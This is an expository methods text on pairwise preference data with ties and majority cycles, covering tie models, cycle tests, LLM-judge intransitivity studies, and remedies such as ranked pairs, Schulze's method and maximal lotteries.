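The standard error is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the six counts, which is 0.46. The cycle sum is 3.0 standard errors from zero. If 180 different people had given these answers and the model were correct, a deviation this large would occur in about 0.3% of surveys. When the same people judge several pairs, their answers aren't independent, so resampling whole respondents is a safer way to estimate the error.

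A large cycle sum doesn't always mean that the majorities form a cycle. If A gets 60% against B and B gets 60% against C, the model predicts that A gets 69% against C. A result of 90% would fit the model as badly as some cycles do, but the majorities would still rank A above B and B above C.

A small cycle sum doesn't prove consistency either. With ten answers per pair, the sum for a cycle with two-thirds support on every step is typically only 1.8 standard errors from zero. With ten options, testing each of the 120 groups of three at the 5% level produces about six false alarms if the model is correct. A stricter limit of 0.05/120 prevents most of these but requires more data to detect a real cycle.

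When the data include ties, the same test works for Davidson's model if the analyst uses only the answers that favour one option over the other. For Rao and Kupper's model, the analyst replaces the log odds with the logarithm of the strength ratio from the single-pair formula and estimates the standard error by resampling.

Both tie models also predict that ν is the same for every pair. Davidson's estimate from a single pair is t/√(ab), and Rao and Kupper's is √((a + t)(b + t)/(ab)). In the line experiment, Rao and Kupper's estimate is 1.46, 1.41 and 1.49 for lines that differ by 1, 5 and 11 pixels. It rises to 2.26 at 20 pixels, but that estimate depends on only nine wrong answers.

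### Ties on chatbot leaderboards

A constant ν fit the ties in Chatbot Arena poorly. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* fitted 30 versions of these models to nearly 1.4 million votes on 129 chatbots, and a fifth of the votes were ties. With one tie parameter for all pairs, both classic models had errors of more than 10% on ties.

The paper therefore let ν vary between pairs, calculating each pair's value from characteristics of the two chatbots. This reduced the error on ties by two orders of magnitude and also improved the fit to wins and losses. Its main ranking uses 20 tie parameters per chatbot, or 2,580 in total, for 3,455 pairs with votes. So many parameters should fit the existing votes closely, but the paper also reports improvements in predicting new votes, which is a harder test.

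The ranking at the top of the leaderboard was stable across rating models, so the better tie model hardly mattered there. Lower positions varied more, but mainly depending on whether the model allowed for correlations between chatbots' performances.

Pair-specific tie rates still don't explain why people tie. Tang and colleagues found that ties are more common on easy and objective questions, so a leaderboard could also let ν depend on the question.

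### Ties in reward models

Reward models usually learn their scores by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to annotators' choices. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) explains that this assumes the randomness in those choices comes from annotators' individual biases, which follow the same logistic distribution for every prompt and pair of replies. A reply that half of annotators love and half hate can therefore get the same score as one that everyone finds average.

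If the form has no tie option, forced answers may also make the scores too similar. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) assumes that people follow Rao and Kupper's model and toss a coin whenever they would have called a tie. An ordinary reward model trained on these answers then counts each tie, on average, as half a win for each side. When ν is 3, it estimates a true strength ratio of 2 as 1.69 and a ratio of 4 as 2.96.

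The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that judges who would answer "equal" choose at random when forced to pick. In Rao and Kupper's model, a judge who answers "equal" has still sensed a small difference. If she follows it when forced to choose, her answers fit the ordinary Bradley-Terry model and the scores are correct. In the line experiment, would-be ties split about 55 to 45, which is close to random, but the choices may still have carried some real information.

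Liu, Ge and Zhu corrected for the supposed error while training on a public dataset of human choices that contained no ties. With a very small language model, the correction raised the share of held-out choices the model matched from 53.3% to 60.4%. With a larger model, one AI judge preferred the corrected version's replies in 55.8% of the comparisons where it picked a winner, and a second judge did so in 53.7%.

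Those results used a ν of 5, which implies that equally good replies tie two thirds of the time. But when the same two AI systems looked for ties in the dataset of more than 160,000 pairs, one found 847 (about 0.5%) and the other found 3,553 (about 2%). The correction may therefore have helped for reasons unrelated to how often people see two replies as equal. No human-labelled ties were available to check this.

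### Ties in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A reply's score depends on how much more probable it is under the model being trained than under the starting model. Training raises the preferred reply's score relative to the rejected one's. Developers commonly discard ties before training, as Llama 3's developers did with pairs of similar replies.

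Chen and colleagues tested whether those ties are useful. For each sentence in a translation task, they generated 32 translations and graded them with an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest grades formed a tie. They also ran a summarisation experiment, in which about 15% of the pairs were ties.

Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better reply marked as the winner, made the results worse. Replacing the Bradley-Terry model with either tie model prevented this. Training then pushed the scores of tied replies together. The language model reached about the same quality as it did with clear pairs alone, while changing less from its starting point.

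The models trained with ties were also better at recognising ties. The next table shows how often each version correctly classified new translation pairs under Rao and Kupper's model, at the setting with the highest accuracy.

| Training | Clear pairs | Ties | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% | 60.1% |
| DPO, ties added as wins | 72.0% | 62.1% | 67.0% |
| DPO with Rao and Kupper's model | 74.5% | 71.7% | 73.1% |

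Davidson's model did about as well, at 73.8% overall under its own rule. Recognising ties lowered accuracy somewhat on clear pairs. Half of the test pairs were ties by construction, so a project with fewer ties would gain less.

Chen's slides for *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* report further gains in 2025 experiments. In one translation test, a pair counted as a tie if quality measures disagreed about which translation was better, and the tie models scored better on every measure. In a school mathematics test, ties were random pairs of solutions to problems that the model had solved correctly in all eight attempts. The tie models again did better, apparently because they preserved correct answers.

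The experiments use "tie" to mean similar quality, disagreement between judges, or two correct answers. Each may be a good reason not to push two scores apart, but the experiments don't show how people pressing an "equal" button would affect training.

Adding a tie category doesn't help with cycles, because DPO still gives each reply one score. Dong and colleagues show that a more detailed reward model can make this problem more visible. A model that can't distinguish two replies has to score them equally, which loses information but may hide a cycle. Once it can distinguish them, it also has to fit the contradictory majorities. In their 2026 experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, the error from these contradictions rose as the representation became more detailed, and the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

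### When to use a model and when a threshold

A rating model is the better choice for a long list with few answers per pair, provided that people mostly agree on the order and differ because of random error. For example, Chatbot Arena's 129 chatbots make 8,256 pairs, 58% of which had no votes in the data described above. A threshold can't decide those pairs, and it would have to exceed 99.2% of all voters to rule out every possible cycle.

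A threshold is better when the result is a claim about people, such as "most respondents prefer x". Scores alone don't support such claims. In Davidson's model, 40 responses for x, 25 for y and 35 ties give the same strength ratio as 8 for x, 5 for y and 87 ties. A threshold also suits a short list on which groups of respondents firmly disagree, because the model would average their preferences and hide the disagreement.

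Rao and Kupper's model suits ties that come from differences too small to notice. Davidson's model is easier to explain, because it ranks options by wins plus half the ties when every pair has the same number of answers. Neither model should use a single tie parameter if ν differs widely between pairs.

When a list is long and the choice among its top options is important, a project can use both methods. It can fit a model to find the leading three or four options, then show every pair of them equally often to new respondents. Those answers are enough to test the cycle sum and apply a threshold, so the project doesn't have to compare every pair on the original list.

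## Checking for cycles and deciding what to do with them

If the threshold is too low to rule out cycles, the analyst has to check for them before naming a winner. The check has six steps.

1. For every pair, count the supporters of each option, the ties and the skipped answers.
2. Apply the count and threshold that the designer chose before seeing the data.
3. For each pair that passes, draw an arrow from the winner to the loser. Leave the other pairs unconnected.
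4. Cross out any option that has no arrow coming in or no arrow going out, together with its arrows, and repeat. If nothing remains, there is no cycle. Otherwise, start at any remaining option and follow the arrows between remaining options until one comes up twice.
5. Find the weakest arrow in each cycle, using the same count as in step 2.
6. Ask whether sampling error could explain that arrow.

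A long list may contain too many cycles to examine one by one. A program can instead use an algorithm that Robert Tarjan published in 1972, which finds groups of options in which following the arrows can lead from any option to any other. Any such group with more than one option contains a cycle.

### Four options with ties

Suppose 100 respondents rank four options, and some of them tie options.

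| Respondents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C, D |
| 28 | B, C, D, A |
| 14 | C first, A and D tied, B last |
| 12 | C, D, A, B |
| 8 | A and B tied for first, C and D tied for last |
| 8 | A and C tied for first, B and D tied for last |

These rankings give the following table of pairs.

| Result | For | Against | Ties | Share of all | Share of expressed | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
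| A over B | 64 | 28 | 8 | 64% | 69.6% | 36 |
| B over C | 66 | 34 | 0 | 66% | 66.0% | 32 |
| C over A | 54 | 38 | 8 | 54% | 58.7% | 16 |
| A over D | 46 | 40 | 14 | 46% | 53.5% | 6 |
| B over D | 66 | 26 | 8 | 66% | 71.7% | 40 |
| C over D | 92 | 0 | 8 | 92% | 100% | 92 |

If any lead counts as a win, all six pairs get an arrow. No arrow leads out of D, so D drops out. The other three options form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

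If an arrow requires a majority of all respondents, the arrow from A to D disappears, because only 46 people prefer A to D. The cycle remains, because its weakest arrow has 54 supporters.

With a 60% threshold, C no longer beats A on either count. No arrow then leads to A, so A drops out, followed by B, C and D, and no cycle remains. A 60% threshold is enough for these answers, but ruling out every cycle among four options takes 75%. Here, that would leave only one win, C over D.

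C over A is the weakest arrow in the cycle, whichever count the analyst uses. If the population were evenly split between C and A, a random sample of 92 people with a preference would give C at least 54 supporters about 6% of the time. For each of the other two arrows, the corresponding chance is below 1 in 1,000. The survey is good evidence that most people with a preference favour A over B and B over C, but the evidence for C over A falls just short of the usual 5% standard. The analyst can report a cycle in the sample but shouldn't claim that the population has one.

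### How often elections produce cycles

Large elections rarely produce cycles at the top. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) searched four collections of ranked ballots for a candidate who beats every other.

| Collection | Contests | Contests without such a winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, mostly public elections | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 0 |
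| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

These figures count contests without a winner, which may or may not contain cycles. Todd and Volić draw no arrow between tied candidates, so a tie for the top also leaves a contest without a winner. Such ties are common in small groups, and the online polls that do have a winner average only 33 ballots for nine options. The count also misses any cycle among the losers in a contest with a clear winner.

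Both American exceptions are real cycles, but each includes a pair decided by very few votes. In a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight voters had changed sides between Worlobah and Arab, Arab would have beaten everyone. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

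Cycles are less common in polls with more votes. In an earlier set of polls, Andrew Myers, who runs the online polling service, found cycles in 17% of those with at least 10 votes, 2.1% of those with at least 100, and 1.2% of those with at least 300.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) separates ties from cycles more clearly. In 86% of its elections, one option beats all others. In another 8%, at least one option is unbeaten but ties with its closest rivals. The remaining 6% or so must contain a cycle, since every option loses to another. The same calculation gives 35% for its rankings of cities. The collection also includes sporting contests such as Formula 1 and the Tour de France, so its averages don't describe a typical group of voters.

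Evidence on committees is harder to interpret because few committees record how each member ranks every option. A summary of 37 earlier studies found cycles in 25 of 265 elections, large and small (9.4%). That figure may be too high, because researchers are more likely to report a vote that produced a cycle than one that didn't.

### Human and AI judges of AI outputs

Common datasets of human judgments on AI outputs lack the comparisons needed to find cycles. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu et al., 2025) used human judgments from AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, on about 650 questions. Each question has only two answers, which can't form a cycle. Chatbot Arena's votes can't reveal cycles in one person's preferences either, because each visitor judges a single pair. To measure cycles in human judgments, a project should have the same people compare every pair among at least three answers to the same question.

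AI judges are easier to study because they can compare every pair cheaply. But the published rates of cycles range from below 1% to more than 80%, largely because researchers count ties differently.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two AI judges compare answers from groups of three chatbots to about 800 questions. They showed each judge every pair in both orders and averaged the judge's probability of preferring each answer. When any average above 50% counted as a win, the judges were inconsistent on 0.25% to 2.9% of the questions. Exact ties almost never occurred, so nearly all of these cases were cycles.

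They then treated averages between 47.5% and 52.5% as ties and counted every pattern that isn't a weak order. The rate rose to between 4% and 8% for GPT-4-Turbo and to between 21% and 23% for the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo. So in most of GPT-3.5-Turbo's inconsistencies, as with the coffee drinker, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A didn't tie with C.

*Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the cycle incidence rate, the percentage of samples that contain at least one cycle. In the paper's tests, each sample consists of four answers to one question, and a tie produces no arrow between the two answers. The rate ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, though another passage in the paper gives a maximum of 6.7%. A judge that picked the winner of every comparison at random, with no ties, would have a rate of 62.5%.

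The share of samples that contain a cycle depends on the number of answers in each sample. Without ties, any four answers that contain a cycle contain one or two cycles of three. So if 8% of groups of four contain a cycle, between 2% and 4% of groups of three form one, which is close to the rates that Xu and colleagues found without the tie range.

Yu and colleagues draw a tie as arrows in both directions. They record a tie when the judge changes its choice after the two answers swap places. They then measure the share of answers that belong to an inconsistent group. With seven answers per question, this share was 68% for the judge Qwen2.5-Max and 82% for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

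| Study | Inconsistent cases | Ties | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, no tie range | groups of three that form a cycle | almost none | 0.25–2.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, with tie range | groups of three that don't form a weak order | count if they don't carry over | 4–8% and 21–23% |
| Liu and colleagues | samples of four with a cycle | no arrow | 5–8% |
| Yu and colleagues | answers in an inconsistent group | arrows both ways | 68% and 82% |

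Suppose a judge compares seven answers in pairs and finds a tie in every pair but one. The cycle incidence rate counts no cycle here, but the measure used by Yu and colleagues puts all seven answers in an inconsistent group, because it treats ties as two-way arrows, and these connect all the answers.

This also explains why a tie option appears to help in one study and hurt in others. Liu and colleagues tried four sets of instructions on one judge and found cycle rates from 2.3% to 6.7%. They attribute the low rates to cautious instructions that led the judge to declare more ties, which left fewer arrows to form a cycle. In contrast, Yu and colleagues found that letting Qwen2.5-Max declare a tie raised its average inconsistency from 68% to about 77%. Xu and colleagues also found more inconsistencies in three of four comparisons, but their count includes ties that aren't transitive.

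A low cycle rate doesn't show that a judge is accurate. The instructions with the 2.3% cycle rate also had the lowest accuracy, at 76.8%, compared with 85.7% for those with the 6.7% rate. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also reports that asking a judge to reason before choosing made it more accurate but less transitive. A published cycle rate should therefore come with the judge's accuracy, the number of options per sample and the share of pairs with an arrow, which was about 92% in the main comparison by Liu and colleagues. Newer models have replaced the judges in these studies, so a project should measure its own judge.

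### Remedies that change the answers or the threshold

The simplest remedy is to leave the weakest pair undecided. In the example, a 60% threshold leaves C and A undecided, but it also removes A's win over D, which wasn't part of the cycle. Such extra undecided pairs are the main drawback of a higher threshold.

Collecting more answers helps if the cycle comes from sampling error or from mistakes that favour neither side. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all the questions and both orders, they found no cycle among 20 chatbots. When they used only one judgment per question, with the answers in random order, they found a cycle of three. But if the population itself has a cycle, a larger sample will only confirm it. The designer should decide in advance how many answers to add.

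Cycles are less likely when respondents sort the options into fewer levels, and they can't occur with two levels if everyone sorts every option. Respondents need to be asked a new question, because an analyst who converts their existing rankings into two levels can influence the winner by choosing where to divide them. If each respondent in the example accepts only her first choices, including ties for first, A wins with 46 acceptances, ahead of B with 36 and C with 34. If each instead accepts everything except what she ranks last, C wins with 92, ahead of A with 72 and B with 66.

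### Dropping the weakest link

Two well-known methods overrule the weakest majorities in a cycle and leave other wins in place where possible. Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the wins from strongest to weakest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In the example, the order by margin is

- C over D (92)
- B over D (40)
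- A over B (36)
- B over C (32)
- C over A (16), which would complete a cycle and is therefore left out
- A over D (6)

The accepted wins give the ranking A, B, C, D. Unlike the 60% threshold, ranked pairs keeps the small win of A over D.

Schulze's method compares chains of wins, where a chain is as strong as its weakest win. The chain from A to C through B has wins of strength 36 and 32, so its strength is 32. C's direct win over A has strength 16, so A ranks above C. Comparing the other pairs in the same way again gives the ranking A, B, C, D.

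With three options, both methods drop the weakest link of a cycle. With four or more, they can choose different winners when cycles overlap, but this seems to be rare in elections. Todd and Volić compared the two methods in the 16 American and Scottish contests without a clear winner, and report that the methods agreed in every case except for complications from ties.

### Winning votes and margins

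Both methods need a measure of how strong a win is, and ties can change which link is weakest. This measure can be the number of people who support the win (winning votes), the margin, or the share of expressed preferences. In the next example, which has 100 respondents and three options, each measure produces a different winner.

| Result | For | Against | Ties | Winning votes | Margin | Share of expressed |
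|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55 | 10 | **55.0%** |
| B over C | 36 | 24 | 40 | **36** | 12 | 60.0% |
| C over A | 39 | 31 | 30 | 39 | **8** | 55.7% |

The bold figures mark the weakest link under each measure.

- By winning votes, B over C is the weakest. Dropping it leaves C over A and A over B, so C wins.
- By margin, C over A is the weakest. Dropping it leaves A over B and B over C, so A wins.
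- By share of expressed preferences, A over B is the weakest. Dropping it leaves B over C and C over A, so B wins.

The group's pairwise results can form a cycle even if every respondent is consistent. In a group of 100, for example, ten people could hold each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. The other 70 could each tie two options: 21 put A first, 16 put B first, 19 put A last and 14 put B last.

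Choosing a measure means deciding how to count a tie. Under winning votes, a tie adds nothing to a win, just like a vote against it. Someone who worries about wins with little active support, such as B's win over C with the support of only 36 of the 100 people, may prefer this measure. The margin counts a tie as halfway between a vote for and a vote against, and the share of expressed preferences ignores it.

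It is sensible to measure the strength of a pairwise win with the same count used for the threshold. If the threshold is a share of all respondents, the matching measure is winning votes, which is that share before dividing by n. Using a margin to decide the pairs and winning votes to repair the cycle treats ties in two different ways.

The Minneapolis election shows why a report should state how it measures the strength of a win. By the margins Todd and Volić published, the weakest win in the cycle is Worlobah's 15-vote win over Arab, so ranked pairs and Schulze's method should both choose Arab. But Todd and Volić list Worlobah as the winner under both methods, perhaps because they used a different measure of strength.

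### Returning a set or choosing by lottery

An analyst who doesn't want to overrule any majority can return the smallest set of options in which every member beats every option outside it. In the first example, this set is A, B and C under simple majority, since all three beat D. The set is useful as a shortlist but may be large.

Undecided pairs can make the set larger still. If a win requires more than half of all respondents, A no longer beats D, and the smallest set that meets the definition contains all four options. A variant requires only that nothing outside the set beats a member, and the smallest such set is again A, B and C. The variant is usually more useful when there are many ties, because an undecided pair doesn't force an obviously weak option onto the shortlist.

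A maximal lottery instead picks one option at random, using probabilities that leave no rival with an advantage. If someone compares the chosen option with any fixed rival, the average margin is never in the rival's favour. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. For the first example this gives

- A: 32 / 84 = 38%
- B: 16 / 84 = 19%
- C: 36 / 84 = 43%

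D has no chance because it loses to all three. C is the most likely choice, although ranked pairs puts it third. If the analyst leaves out ties and uses shares of expressed preferences, the probabilities change slightly, to 36%, 20% and 44%.

A lottery treats the three majorities in a cycle more evenly than dropping one of them does, but a committee may find it hard to defend a decision made by chance. The lottery also handles close results badly when there is no cycle, because an option that beats every other by a single vote is given a 100% probability of winning.

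Chance is less of a problem for a chatbot, which already produces varied replies. In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which applies the same idea to training. The method looks for a language model whose replies win, on average, at least half of their comparisons with those of any alternative model. It uses predicted results for pairs of replies rather than one score per reply, so it can represent a cycle. Their version penalises moving too far from the starting model, so the result isn't exactly a maximal lottery. If the training data count a tie as half a win for each side, the method works with margins.

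### Real disagreement or noise

The case for removing a cycle is strongest when the cycle comes from unreliable judgments, as GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistencies did when Xu and colleagues used it to compare three chatbots of similar quality. Of the 68 inconsistent cases, 67 involved a pair on which GPT-4-Turbo's choice depended on which answer came first. Its judgments were inconsistent for about 11% of the questions with such a pair and 0.5% of the rest.

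Training a model on contradictory comparisons may also make it slightly worse. Liu and colleagues trained a language model on an AI judge's comparisons after removing arrows that contradicted an estimated overall ranking. The model scored 52.9% on a benchmark of difficult questions, compared with 51.6% when they kept the cycles and 51.0% when they reversed the arrows instead. Scores varied by about one percentage point between runs, so this is modest evidence for removing doubtful results and against reversing them.

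Yu and colleagues filtered out about a fifth of a judge's training data to remove inconsistencies. On average, the share of answers in inconsistent groups fell from 64.3% to 50.5%, while agreement with human judgments rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. Training on consistent examples makes a judge more consistent, so the small gain in agreement is a better measure of whether its judgments improved.

These methods assume that most cycles are errors, but even one careful judge can produce a cycle for good reasons. Yu and colleagues, for example, describe three answers that differ in rigour, vividness and richness.

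| | Rigour | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | C | B |
| Middle | B | A | C |
| Worst | C | B | A |

If the judge prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three qualities, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Asking the same question again won't remove this cycle. Asking about each quality separately would show what each answer is good at and let the project team decide how much each quality matters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may remove valid preferences in such cases.

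A group's cycle can likewise reflect a real division. In the first example, 30 people rank A above B and B above C, 28 rank B above C and C above A, and 26 rank C above A and A above B. No one made a mistake. Ranked pairs chooses A even though 54 people prefer C to A and only 38 prefer A to C, and reporting only that A won would hide this disagreement.

To tell whether a cycle comes from noise or disagreement, the analyst can repeat the three comparisons with new respondents, show each pair in both orders, and ask some people the same questions again. A cycle that disappears was probably noise. If it returns with clear majorities and most individuals answer consistently, it reflects disagreement within the group. If the project still needs one winner, the analyst should publish the table of pairs alongside the result and state which majority was overruled.
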